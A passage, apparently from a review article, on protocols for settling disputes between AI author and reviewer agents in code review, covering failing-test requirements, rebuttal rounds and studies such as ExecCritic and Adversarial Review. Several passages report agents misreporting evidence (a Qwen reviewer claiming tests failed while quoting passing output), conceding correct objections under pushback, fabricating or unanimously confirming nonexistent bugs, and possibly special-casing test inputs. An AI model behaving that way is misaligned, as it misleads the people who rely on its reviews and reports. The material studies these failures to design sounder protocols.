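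When the same wording won't fit both cases, the test's designers can at least use the same templates. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) has a model generate arguments for right and wrong answers, and inserts both into the same four levels of rebuttal, which range from plain disagreement to a claim backed by a journal citation. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) instead gives models that start with a correct answer pushback containing no new information, and gives models that start with a wrong answer relevant evidence. That design suits a study of whether models respond to evidence, but an author agent could get a perfect score by accepting any objection that came with supporting detail, and reviewer agents can supply plenty of detail for a false claim.

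Equal numbers of right and wrong objections are a sensible starting point because they give similarly precise estimates of both error rates. Bui used 238 valid and 238 mistaken hints on a set of exam questions. Anyone who knows what share of their own reviewer's objections are right can then reweight the results, as in the calculation above.

Some of the correct objections should also be complete enough that only the author's ability limits the repair. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) does this for text revision by using the same fixed rules to write the feedback and judge the result, so bad feedback can't explain a failed revision. In a contest test, these cases would distinguish an author that dismisses a correct objection from one that accepts it but can't fix the defect.

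Every protocol should start from the same saved drafts. Tanveer did this by giving each reviewer the same solution. In Bui's hidden-test experiment, each method produced its own patches, and the share that passed before any complaint ranged from 1.9% to 9.4% on 3.8 Flash. Part of the difference in some of the final pass rates is therefore unrelated to the response to review.

For each objection, the test should record whether the author changed the work, whether the work meets the challenged requirement afterwards, and whether anything else broke. Neither agent may have access to the hidden tests or labels, and the labels should be final before anyone compares the protocols.

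One run is not enough to compare two methods, because the one that scores higher can change from run to run. Bui tested a version of his method that writes the record only when the agent is unsure. In the first run on 20 coding tasks, this version passed 14 and the unmodified agent passed 11. Over two runs, the totals were 21 for this version and 23 for the unmodified agent, so in the second run they must have passed 7 and 12.

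Both error rates are also imprecise when measured on few objections. In the example of 100 objections, the wrongful acceptance rate of 10 in 40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%, and the wrongful rejection rate of 6 in 60 has an interval of about 5% to 20%. With 400 wrong objections and the same error rate, the first interval would narrow to about 21% to 29%. Even zero errors in 27 cases is compatible with a true error rate of around 10%.

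Repeated runs of one task don't count as new tasks, because an agent that misreads a specification once will probably do it again. Bui therefore keeps the runs of each task together when calculating intervals. He also corrects for the number of comparisons, and only 25 of his 85 main comparisons remain statistically significant after that correction.

### Who decides which objections are right?

Hidden tests work well as labels when they cover the behaviour in dispute, but often they don't, and then passing them doesn't prove an objection wrong. In Guo and colleagues' study of model-generated tests, rejecting a patch that failed such a test was right 82% of the time, but accepting a patch that passed was right only 30% of the time, because one generated test covers much less behaviour than an official suite. The exact percentages depend on how many of the patches were defective, but a failing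 test is better evidence for an objection than a passing test is against it.

Mislabelled objections can make a protocol that rejects too many objections look better than it is. In the worked example, if four of the 40 "wrong" objections were actually right, but the tests missed those defects and the author rejected all four, the true wrongful rejection rate would be 10 in 64, or about 16%, not 10%. The wrongful acceptance rate would also rise slightly, to 28%.

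Many studies use a language model to label cases that tests can't settle. Bui had a second model check 506 of the labels, and it agreed with 496. This suggests the labels are consistent, but both models could be wrong in the same way. The choice of judge can also change the results. In *RAudit* (2026), three of the five models under test moved into a different behavioural category when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o as the judge of identical responses to 1,000 reasoning problems.

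*Seq@K* (2026) allows for uncertainty in the objections. Its annotator, also a language model, receives each revision without its score or the identity of the model that made it, and labels every requested change as valid, interpretive, unclear or invalid. Of 1,035 revisions, 131 followed feedback with no valid request. The "interpretive" label would suit many real code-review comments, such as criticism of a compromise the developer chose on purpose.

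A contest test could keep objections of uncertain correctness in a separate group and calculate both error rates twice, first treating them all as right and then all as wrong. If the same protocol wins both times, the uncertain labels don't matter much. If the winner changes, people who know the intended behaviour need to settle the uncertain cases before anyone can rank the protocols.

Those people could also supply wrong objections that are more realistic than those a test designer would invent. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* draws on 54,791 comments by coding agents on real projects, including some that developers disputed. Someone would still have to check which of those developers were right.

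## What changes when the reviewer must supply a failing test?

Under this protocol, the author agent changes nothing until the reviewer agent has supplied a test that reproduces the alleged bug. In the leap-year dispute, the reviewer would have to write a test that parses "2000-02-29" and expects a date. If the function is correct, the test passes and the objection is rejected without any change to the code. If the function is defective, the test fails and the author has an exact example of what to fix.

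Requiring a failing test is attractive because running a test takes less effort than arguing and is more reliable. But a reviewer can write a bad test, and some true objections are very hard to express as tests.

### The protocol, step by step

In this section, *A* is the author's current draft and *R* is its revision. A program called a harness runs all the tests in a clean copy of the project, so neither agent has to be trusted to report its own results.

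1. The reviewer submits a test *t*, the exact command that runs it, a prediction of how it will fail, and the passage in the specification that requires the behaviour.
2. The harness runs *t* on *A* several times. If the test passes or can't run, the reviewer may correct it a fixed number of times. After that the objection lapses and *A* stands.
3. The harness compares the failure with the prediction. If the reviewer predicted a wrong date and the run stopped at a missing library, the test goes back to the reviewer.
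4. A checker that took no part in the dispute reads the test beside the specification, and decides whether the specification really requires the behaviour.
5. The harness locks the test, and the author revises the code to produce *R*.
6. The harness runs *t* and the existing tests on *R*. If anything fails, the author tries again, up to a limit. If it runs out of attempts, *A* stays in place and the objection stays on record as right but unrepaired.

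In symbols, an accepted revision satisfies *t*(*A*) = fail, *t*(*R*) = pass, and *s*(*R*) = pass for every existing test *s* that passed on *A*. The formula omits step 4 because no program can compute it.

| Gate | What it excludes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The test fails on the draft | Complaints about defects the code doesn't have | A test with a wrong expectation |
| It fails repeatedly, for the predicted reason | Broken set-ups and most random failures | A wrong expectation that fails every time |
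| The specification requires the behaviour | Wrong expectations and invented requirements | Misreadings that the checker shares with the reviewer |
| The test passes on the revision | Edits that leave the defect in place | A repair that handles only the tested input |
| The old tests still pass | Repairs that break tested behaviour | Damage that no test covers |

If the author tries to fix the bug by deleting the entire century rule, the old tests will catch the error only if one of them checks 29 February 1900, so a careful reviewer would also include that date in its own test.

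It also helps to run the test on the code from before the author's changes. If the test passes there and fails on the draft, the author has changed existing behavior. If it fails on both, the reviewer is objecting that the author left something out. This result is useful information, but the harness shouldn't use it to dismiss an objection, because either kind can be right.

### How much does a test result help?

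Guo and colleagues measured what happens when reviewers get test results instead of an agent's own account of its work. They had three coding agents attempt issues from open-source projects, and labelled each attempt by running the project's official tests. The main set contains 154 attempts by GPT-5.4, of which 101 were defective, usually because something was missing. Six older or smaller models, ranging from Llama-3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, reviewed the attempts. Each could accept, reject or answer "uncertain".

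One of these attempts shows how a reviewer can miss a defect when only reading a patch. The issue was a request for Django, a Python web framework, to reject anything except true or false in a certain kind of database query. GPT-5.4 added a check that the value was in the list (True, False), and a test for it. But in Python the integer 1 equals True, so 1 was still accepted. The Llama reviewer voted to accept the patch all five times when it saw only the patch, and to reject it all five times when it also saw that the official test had failed.

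Giving the reviewers more of the agent's own account of its work helped little. With the full record of the agent's steps, one mid-sized reviewer caught only 17% of the omissions. Guo and colleagues also tried organising the evidence into notes that matched the changed code to the requirements and listed possible gaps, without checking them. On the design set, GPT-4.1 with these notes caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the good patches, so the notes had mostly made it more likely to reject any patch.

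They then compared those unchecked notes with official test results on 122 further attempts, 90 of them defective:

| Reviewer | Defects caught, notes only | Defects caught, test results | Good patches rejected, notes only | Good patches rejected, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
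| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

These figures are an upper bound, since nobody has official tests for new work. The same tests supplied the labels, so a reviewer could get a perfect score by repeating the result it was shown. The table mainly shows that most of the models will follow a decisive result when they have one.

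The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model often didn't supply a failing test when required to. In a follow-up audit of 198 cases where it had rejected a good patch, 173 of the rejections contradicted the evidence they cited. A typical one stated that the tests had failed but quoted a line showing that they had passed. The harness should read the test result itself, since this doesn't require a model.

The more realistic experiment used tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the issue and the patch. The system first rejected empty patches, then patches that introduced errors detectable by static analysis (inspecting code without running it). It then ran a generated test on the remaining patches and sent any that were still undecided to the Llama reviewer. On 121 attempts, the system caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the good patches.

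By a rough estimate from the published counts, a strict failing-test rule with this test writer would have protected nearly all the good patches but let most of the defects through. The system rejected 21 of the 32 good patches, 19 on the Llama reviewer's opinion and two on the automatic checks. If unproven objections had lapsed, only those two would have been rejected. But the automatic checks settled only 36 attempts in all, including those two, so they can have caught at most 34 of the 89 defects, compared with 68 for the full system. Of those 34, 14 or 15 were empty patches, which can be rejected without a test.

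Guo and colleagues kept a generated test only if it failed on the repository before the patch. That filter suits objections about omissions, but it would discard any test for a regression, because such a test passes on the old code by definition.

### How an agent writes and validates the test

*ExecCritic* gives the most detailed recipe. A Test agent receives the issue and the unrepaired code, but never sees the attempted repair, so it can't copy that repair's misunderstanding. (It can still arrive at the same misunderstanding independently.) It submits a test, an exact command, and a short structured statement that *ExecCritic* calls a behaviour contract. The contract has to name:

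- the public function or workflow that the test uses, and the input that triggers the bug;
- the minimum corrected behaviour that the test expects;
- the evidence for that expectation in the issue, the documentation or existing tests;
- at least one other plausible reading of the issue, which the agent considered and rejected;
- tempting details that the test deliberately leaves unchecked.

The last two items help prevent a reviewer's typical errors, because the agent has to consider other readings before it commits to one. The agent is also instructed to check an exact value or message only if the issue, the documentation or an existing public test specifies it. Otherwise, it should test the weakest observable property that the issue guarantees and the current code violates.

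The harness then runs the test and requires what the paper calls a clean failure. A failed assertion counts, as does a crash caused by the code itself. A missing dependency, a timeout or a test that the harness can't find produces a diagnostic message and no verdict. The Test agent gets at most five submissions. Once a test qualifies, the harness locks it, and a separate Repair agent revises the code in response to the test's output.

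This validation leaves a large gap because the harness checks that the contract contains the right fields, but not whether it is true. To measure the gap, *ExecCritic* also ran each test on the known correct repair, where it should pass. An open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters produced a test that failed before the repair and passed after it for only 22.2% of issues. Training raised that to 62.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8%. The training covered only Python, and the trained model did about as well on Rust (66.7%) but reached only 26.1% on C and 2.4% on Java.

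Poor tests were worse than no tests. The Qwen Repair agent solved 61.2% of tasks with no test, 57.3% with tests from the untrained Qwen model, and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent could submit its patch despite a failing test, but evidently this didn't fully protect it from poor tests.

Even good tests cover only a narrow range of behaviour. GPT-5.6's own success rate rose from 81.5% to 85.7% with tests it had generated, but on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks tend to require more separate behaviours, it rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%. Feedback from the official tests raised it to 73.4%. Narrow coverage matters less in a dispute over one objection, where a single test may cover everything at issue.

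*ExecCritic* hides the test's source from the Repair agent, but an author needs to read a test to dispute it. In a contest, it would be better to let the author read the test but not edit it. The author might then special-case 29 February 2000, so the reviewer could hold back a second input, such as 29 February 2400, for the final check.

Some systems that *ExecCritic* surveys revise the test during the repair instead of locking it. This can correct a weak test, but it also changes the standard that the author agent has to meet. *ExecCritic* also describes Google's bug-reproduction agent, which uses generated tests both to guide repairs and to rank them.

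The test should also stay in the project after the dispute ends. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* found that, in artificial histories, a policy that stopped checking after the first success detected none of the defects that later came back. Agents drafted tests from review comments, and rerunning those tests when relevant code changed reduced the share of live problems wrongly marked as resolved to 13%. The remaining errors came from inadequate tests and ambiguous specifications.

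### Who checks the test against the specification?

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes hardening tests, which guard against future regressions, from catching tests, which are meant to find new bugs in the current change. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes catching tests for risky code changes. Each test must pass on the code before the change and fail on the code after it.

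The better of two methods asks a model what a code change is for and how an attempt at it could go wrong. It plants each of those faults in the old code, writes tests that detect them, and runs the tests on the real change. It produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 4.0% for a method that didn't guess the change's purpose.

A failure of this kind shows only that behaviour has changed, which is often what the engineer wanted. The team asked 41 engineers whether the change in behaviour exposed by a failing test was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, a precision of 19.5% (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 34%), and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. An author agent that had to obey every such test would have made about four unwanted changes for each useful one. A reviewer that starts from a specific complaint might do better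 than a system that searches for bugs without one, but these results don't justify treating a failing test as proof of a bug.

Meta used people for the final check. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, use a second model, in a benchmark where coding agents fix bugs over several turns of conversation. Their problem is the reverse of the reviewer's: an official test sometimes fails a correct patch because the agent's solution differs from the maintainer's in a way that doesn't matter. A judge model can then propose a rewritten test, which has to pass three gates:

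1. At the candidate gate, the rewritten test must pass on the agent's code, and the regression tests must pass too.
2. At the base gate, it must fail on the original, unrepaired code. Otherwise a test that passes on everything would excuse any patch.
3. At the behaviour gate, a reviewer from a different model family must agree that the rewrite still requires what the issue asked for.

If the reviewer is unavailable, the request fails and the official result stands. In one successful request, the agent had written a function that converts battery voltage to a percentage, but its name differed from the one the official test used. The maintainer had chosen that name, and the issue never mentioned it. The rewritten test found the function by its signature and kept every expected value.

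Wu and colleagues report that the process granted 51.2% of requests and refused 62, which implies about 127 in total. The candidate gate stopped 47 and the base gate six. Both gates run code, so most of the bad requests were eliminated before the reviewer had to judge them. Of the roughly 74 requests that remained, the behaviour gate stopped nine that would have weakened the test. One of the nine replaced an optional list of file paths with a single path.

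The behaviour gate can also wrongly approve a change. In one case the reviewer noted that a rewrite had dropped some assertions about asynchronous fields, and approved it anyway. Wu and colleagues don't report how many grants a person would have upheld.

A contest protocol could give the author the same right of reply. If the reviewer's test called a function `parse_day` and the author had named it `read_day`, the author could propose a corrected test. The base gate, which requires a test to fail on the code before the author's change, would need adjusting for disputes over regressions. That earlier code works, so the corrected test should instead fail on a copy of the code with the alleged fault planted in it.

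### How a test can mislead

The hardest bad test to detect is one with a wrong expectation, such as the earlier test that expects 29 February 1900 to parse. It fails for the predicted reason, and the author can make it pass by breaking the code. Only the specification check can catch the error. If the checker is another copy of the reviewer's model, it may get the calendar wrong too, so it should have to quote the rule and apply it to the date.

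Over-specification is a subtler problem because the test is partly right but requires more than the issue does. For one Django issue in the study by Guo and colleagues, such a generated test failed both the agent's patch and the official repair. Expert-made benchmarks also contain over-specified tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* used patches that pass one set of tests and fail a stricter set. After rechecking its labels, it moved seven patches from wrong to correct because the strict test required an implementation detail, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. For 32 of the 55 patches that it still counted as wrong, the issue may not require what the strict test checks.

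In the same study, most of the reviewers' false alarms were objections to behaviour that the official fix shares. A harness with the official fix could have exposed them by running a test for each objection against that fix. In a live dispute there is no official fix, so the checker has to work from the specification alone.

A test can also fail for a reason unrelated to the objection. Guo and colleagues found that an unrelated execution error led a reviewer to reject four of five correct patches. *ExecCritic* describes a case in which the test passed on the correct repair, but a clean-up command afterwards returned an error code. A harness that checked only the final return code would have recorded a failure. The reviewer therefore has to predict the specific failure, including the assertion and the value it expects.

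Flaky tests pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code. Suppose a test fails at random with probability *p*, regardless of the code. The chance that it fails once on the draft and then passes once on the revision is *p*(1 − *p*), which is as high as 25% when *p* is one half. The author would then appear to have fixed a defect that never existed. If the harness requires three failures in a row and then three passes, the chance falls to *p*³(1 − *p*)³, or at most 1.6%. This assumes that the runs are independent, so each one needs a clean copy with no leftover files. As a similar precaution, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* ran both test suites three times on every patch before using it.

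### Right objections that are hard to test

The protocol does worst on true objections that don't make a test fail reliably. If the rule is strict, all of them are wrongly rejected.

A race condition is a fault that depends on the timing of two operations. For example, two people might request the last appointment of the day at the same moment, and the program occasionally gives it to both. If this happens once in 1,000 runs, the reviewer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and it will almost never happen three times in a row. A rule that requires repeated failures, meant to exclude flaky tests, would also exclude this objection. A skilled reviewer can avoid this by writing a test that controls the timing. The test pauses the first request after it has checked that the slot is free, lets the second one finish, and then resumes the first, so the double booking happens every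 time. But that takes more work than an ordinary test, and some code offers no convenient place to pause.

Objections to a security design are even harder to support with a failing test. Suppose a program stores its encryption keys in the same database as the records they protect. It encrypts and decrypts every record correctly, so every functional test passes. The reviewer objects that anyone who steals the database also gets the keys. The reviewer could write a test that fails whenever the keys are in that database, but this would only restate its opinion as code. It could do the same for readability with a test that fails if a function is longer than 40 lines. Such tests satisfy every mechanical check, but they should count only if the specification or the project's style guide contains the rule.

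Some objections that look untestable can be demonstrated by running code. A reviewer might complain that the existing tests don't cover the 400-year exception. The function is correct, so no input makes it fail, but the reviewer can delete the exception from a copy of the code and show that all the existing tests still pass. This uses Meta's method of planting faults to reveal a gap in the tests.

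*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* let its reviewers reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Their remarks on style, security, performance and complexity went into the report as feedback. A correct security objection, such as one about key storage, therefore stays visible, but the author can still ignore it.

### Substitutes for a test

When a reviewer can't supply a test, a protocol can accept weaker evidence and give it correspondingly less force.

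Static analysis comes closest to a test, because a program produces the result and anyone can reproduce it. It can sometimes report that two threads write to the same variable without a lock, without having to trigger the race. Guo and colleagues let a static error reject a patch automatically, but only if the patch had caused it, for example by using a name it never defined. Without that condition, the analysis would have rejected two correct patches in their development set because of warnings that predated the patches. Static analysis catches a limited range of errors. With automatically produced structural evidence, their reviewers could catch missing imports but found only 27% of the cases where a branch of the logic was missing and the code still ran.

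A cited clause of the specification is weaker evidence than a failing test. A harness can confirm that the quotation is genuine, so the reviewer can't invent a requirement, but the quotation doesn't show that the code violates the requirement. In the leap-year case, the reviewer could correctly quote the rule that years divisible by 400 are leap years and still wrongly object to a function that follows it. A clause is most useful for the security objection, where the facts are clear and the dispute is about whether they are acceptable. If the specification says that keys must be stored separately, quoting that clause is enough to support the objection.

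A cited line of code is the weakest evidence, because it shows only that the code exists. That would rule out some invented complaints, like the one about Java setup steps that had never been there. But a reviewer can cite a line accurately and still misread it, as the Qwen model did with its test results. Readers may also give such citations too much credit. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* found that developers acted more often on AI comments attached to a specific place in the code than on general ones. This shows that such comments are easier to use, but not that they are more often right.

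A reasonable arrangement would require the author to revise the work if the reviewer supplies a failing test or identifies a new static error. If the reviewer cites a clause, the author would have to answer in writing. An objection that only cites a line would be recorded, with no response required.

### What the rule costs

Reviews by agents that can run code are now cheap. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, reviewers could write and run their own tests, and the average review cost about 8.6 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, 3.2 cents with Sonnet 5.5 and half a cent with Haiku 5.5. These reviewers did not have to supply a test for each objection, so requiring one would cost more.

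A dedicated test writer uses more steps. *ExecCritic* allows its Test agent 60 turns and ten minutes per issue, and the agent made 40 model calls in each of the two cases the paper describes in detail. Revising code in response to a failing test then took an average of 13 turns, although one of the two repairs needed 75. All this work is wasted if the objection is wrong, but the reviewer does most of it, and the author's code stays unchanged in the meantime.

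The specification check can cost more than fixing the bug. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, fixing bugs with DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash cost an average of 4.3 yuan per task, while the median costs of the judge and the reviewer were 72.3 and 30.4 yuan. Those two models also ran the simulated conversation, so only part of their cost was for checking tests. When people do the check, it takes their attention, though Meta's engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. Meta's system ran overnight on spare computing capacity.

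The biggest drawback of requiring a failing test is probably that correct objections are rejected when the reviewer can't supply one. In the earlier example of 100 objections, 60 of them correct, suppose 45 of the 60 concern behaviour that a test could show. If the reviewer writes valid tests as reliably as GPT-5.6 Sol did in *ExecCritic*, about 40 correct objections are kept and 20 are rejected, a wrongful rejection rate of 33%. With the trained Qwen model, about 28 are kept and 32 are rejected. On a Java project, only one would be kept with that model. These success rates come from tests written for reported bugs, and tests for a reviewer's own objections could be easier or harder to write.

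A rule that rejects 20 correct objections must also block more than 20 of the 40 wrong ones to make fewer errors than an author that accepts everything, and a rule that rejects 32 must block more than 32. None of these studies measured how many wrong objections the complete protocol would block, because none ran it from the reviewer's complaint to the author's revision.

Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how good the author agent is. Across all its models and settings, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* recorded 232 rejections, and 205 of them were of wrong patches, a precision of 88%. But the study deliberately used a sample in which 55 of 90 patches were wrong. By its count, about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, the same reviewers would reject about as many correct patches as wrong ones, with a precision of roughly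 49%. A failing-test rule could therefore be well worth having with a competent author agent, even if it does more harm than good with a careless one.

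## Do rebuttal rounds protect correct work?

Requiring a failing test for each objection excludes objections that nobody can turn into a test. A rebuttal round covers them, because it only requires the two sides to answer each other in writing before anyone changes the work. It probably protects correct work, since language models acting as reviewers often back down when someone disputes their criticism. But they also back down when the criticism is right. The main trials measured pass rates or agreement with human reviewers, so they don't show how large either effect is.

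### How a round works

In the full version of the protocol, the author disputes the objections itself:

1. The harness saves the current draft and blocks edits to it.
2. The reviewer lists its objections, one claim per item. "It rejects 29 February 2000" is acceptable. "Leap-year handling looks fragile" is not, because no reply could show that it was wrong.
3. The author gives each objection its own answer. It can accept the objection, dispute it with evidence, or ask a question. Here it would run the function on "2000-02-29" and attach the date that comes back.
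4. The reviewer replies to each disputed objection by withdrawing it, narrowing it, or supporting it with new evidence. If the function accepts "2000-02-29" but rejects "2000-2-29", the reviewer could narrow its complaint to dates without a leading zero.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, up to a fixed limit, for anything still in dispute.
6. The author edits the work to address the objections it has accepted. Any remaining disputes go to an adjudicator or a default rule.

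Answering each objection separately prevents the author from conceding a whole review in one polite paragraph, or from hiding a point it can't answer among those it can. When the specification is vague, the author can usefully ask questions, such as whether the function has to handle dates before 1582, when the Gregorian calendar began.

### Why nobody may edit during the dispute

If the author edits the code while the reviewer is still replying, the two agents are no longer discussing the same program. Suppose the author deletes the century rule from the correct date function as a precaution and then argues that the original was fine. The reviewer now sees a function that accepts 29 February 1900, so it has a new and valid objection, and the agents no longer discuss whether the original code was right.

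Freezing the work also lets an author agent that wrongly concedes in the first round reverse its position in the second without having to undo any code changes.

Qiu and Gill built this separation into Adversarial Review, their system for reviewing code and plans. They wanted to stop agents from rewriting a solution together while still disagreeing about what was wrong with it. In their instruction file, they warn the author agent against several excuses for editing early, including that the flaw is small and that the critic will agree anyway.

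### Adversarial Review on programming tasks

In Adversarial Review, a critic rather than the author disputes the reviewer's objections. The trials therefore show whether challenging a review helps, but not whether an author agent can defend its own work.

The reviewer inspects the frozen code and writes a review. A fresh critic then considers whether each objection describes a real bug and whether the reviewer missed any. If the critic disagrees with the review, the reviewer revises it, and the exchange continues until they agree or reach five rounds. The author edits the code only after the exchange ends, and then a new review begins.

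Qiu and Gill compared six methods on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which labels 57 of them as hard. One method, MARS, has three separate reviewers and a fourth agent that merges their reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role.

| Method | Agents | Share of all tasks solved | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Author criticises its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
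| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Adversarial Review solved only five more tasks than MARS. Even if it solved every task MARS did plus those five, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in 16. Its ten-task lead over a single reviewer is more convincing, but some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since the author can revise after each new review in Adversarial Review and only once with a single reviewer.

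The gain is also weak evidence that the protocol protects correct work. All six methods used the same prompt for the first draft, so about 77% of the drafts were presumably correct before any review. A protocol that protected every correct draft and repaired nothing would score about 77%. Any score above that must come from repairing wrong programs, perhaps because the critic pointed out bugs that the reviewer had missed.

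The stopping rule also has a flaw. The process ends only if the reviewer finds nothing wrong and the critic agrees at once. Suppose the reviewer claims that the correct function rejects 29 February 2000, the critic refutes this, and the reviewer withdraws the objection. The final review lists no flaws, but the rule still sends the code to the author for another edit because the critic did not agree at once. A protocol meant to protect correct work should accept the draft once the reviewer has withdrawn every objection.

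### When the agents agree on the wrong answer

Qiu and Gill then tested the review stage alone on 100 real pull requests from SWE-PRBench, a benchmark that compares an agent's comments with those of the human reviewers. Another model, GPT-5.2, matched the two sets of comments. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of the agent's comments that match a human one with the share of human comments that the agent found.

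The plain version of Adversarial Review scored lowest, at 0.457. A single reviewer scored 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two separate reviewers 0.503. So the discussion between reviewer and critic apparently made the reviews worse.

In one case, the critic raised a concern about a pull request the reviewer had approved, and Qiu and Gill later confirmed the concern by hand. The reviewer replied confidently with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug. MARS, whose reviewers don't talk to each other, caught it. The reviewer was defending the code, as an author agent would, so an author agent could talk a reviewer out of a correct objection in the same way.

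In another case, the agents agreed on objections too readily. The reviewer reported one real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic endorsed them all and added a speculative one. The judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning that the agents agree without enough evidence and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a more extreme example from a search for security flaws. Ten reviewer agents unanimously confirmed a nonexistent weakness in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A fresh agent refuted the claim by compiling the software and testing it. Agents also unanimously dismissed a flaw in another library, lcms2, that turned out to be real and was later listed in the public register of vulnerabilities.

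Experiments with debating agents suggest the same. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), a study of "disagreement collapse", found a correlation of 0.902 between how often agents gave up correct answers and how prone they were to agree without good reasons. Some correlation is unsurprising because both measures involve agreement. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) identifies conformity as one of three separate ways communication between agents can damage their reasoning, so removing conformity alone might not make debate reliable.

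Telling the agents to prioritise accuracy didn't solve the problem either. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) instructed debating agents to maximise a payoff for correct answers, to discourage them from agreeing for the sake of agreement. The agents switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often as before.

### The three-verdict rule

Qiu and Gill changed what each agent had to produce instead. The critic could previously only agree or disagree. Under the new rule it has three options, and the reviewer's duty depends on which one it chooses:

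| Critic's verdict | When the critic uses it | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Every objection is real and nothing is missing | Keep every objection |
| Disagree with evidence | The critic can cite code that contradicts an objection | Revise or drop the objection |
| Disagree with a concern | The critic doubts an objection but can't cite code against it | Cite code that confirms the bug and keep the objection, or cite code that refutes it and drop it |

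The third verdict lets the critic ask for evidence, but the critic's doubt alone is no longer a reason to drop an objection. If the critic wrote that the leap-year complaint seemed speculative, the reviewer would have to check the century rule and cite the line that proved the complaint right or wrong. The prompt also tells the reviewer not to give in just because the critic used the word "speculative".

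F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of any method on the benchmark. But Qiu and Gill wrote the rule after studying failures on SWE-PRBench and tested it on the same 100 pull requests, so it might work less well on new ones. The other methods also kept their original prompts, and a single reviewer might have improved too if it had to cite code for every objection.

The new prompt has two gaps. It doesn't tell the reviewer what to do when it can find no code that supports or refutes an objection, as might happen when the objection is about a missing feature. It also requires the reviewer to include any additional bug the critic reports, whatever the critic's verdict. This requirement would have kept the real bug in the first case, but also the critic's speculative addition in the second.

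F1 doesn't measure whether the agents' comments are true, because the human reviewers may have missed real bugs or made mistaken complaints. The test also can't show how much correct work the new rule would save, because nobody edits the code.

### A real repair and a patch that grew too large

The largest trial used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Adversarial Review solved 75.2% of them, MARS 72.6%, and the same coding agent without review 71.6%. Adversarial Review thus solved 18 more issues than the agent without review.

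This trial used the older rule with two verdicts, so nobody knows how the evidence rule affects an author that revises its code. Adversarial Review also made the author write a plan and had the agents review it before any coding began. Neither MARS nor the unreviewed agent had this step, which could account for some of the difference.

In one successful case, from the plotting library matplotlib, a function for clearing a chart discarded the user's settings for which labels to hide. Without review, the agent wrote a 45-line patch that restored these settings afterwards, and MARS did much the same in 50 lines. Adversarial Review's reviewer initially made the same mistake, but the critic noticed it. The author then changed about 20 lines to fix the code that was discarding the settings, and only that patch passed the hidden tests.

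A case from the astronomy library astropy had the opposite result. The issue asked for one new option for writing tables. During plan review, the reviewer asked what would happen if someone called the table reader separately. The critic didn't dismiss the question as out of scope, so the author added a reading function and removed an existing setting. This patch failed the hidden tests, while the smaller patch the agent wrote without review passed.

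Qiu and Gill blame the speculative concern for this failure, but the tests show only that the patch was wrong. The reviewer's question might have been reasonable and the author's answer bad. Either way, a rule requiring cited code might not have helped, because the reviewer could easily have cited the existing reader. Someone needed to check whether the issue asked for the change, and Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic to do that.

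Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the unreviewed agent on this benchmark. Each issue takes at least four calls to reviewers and critics, two for the plan and two for the code, and could take 40 with the maximum number of rounds and revisions. Qiu and Gill recommend the method for complex projects and suggest skipping it when the author is confident and the change is low-risk.

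Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also older than Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely raised false alarms in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* If the reviewer rarely raises false alarms, a critic might be useful mainly for finding bugs the reviewer missed.

### An author agent that answers each objection

*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a true rebuttal round, although its agents review scientific papers, not code. Its system first generates questions suited to the paper under review, such as whether the experiments report statistical errors, and assigns each to its own reviewer agent. The reviewers then list alleged weaknesses, each with a description, a category and a location in the paper.

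An author agent reads the whole paper and answers every weakness separately. It rates each criticism as fully valid, partially valid or invalid, and the supporting evidence in the paper as substantial, moderate or weak. The exchange can end when the author gives a well-supported answer that the reviewer can't counter, or when the two agree that the weakness is partly valid. Otherwise it stops after three rounds. The system discards a weakness if its combined score for validity and evidence is below 0.4, and ranks the rest by severity.

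Twelve reviewers identified 36 weaknesses in a paper about language models trained on antibodies. One objection was that the researchers hadn't tried other training objectives. The author agent pointed to the paper's stated reasons and its experiments, and argued that a study isn't badly designed just because it doesn't try everything. The objection scored 0.32, so the system dropped it. The system kept 14 of the 36 weaknesses.

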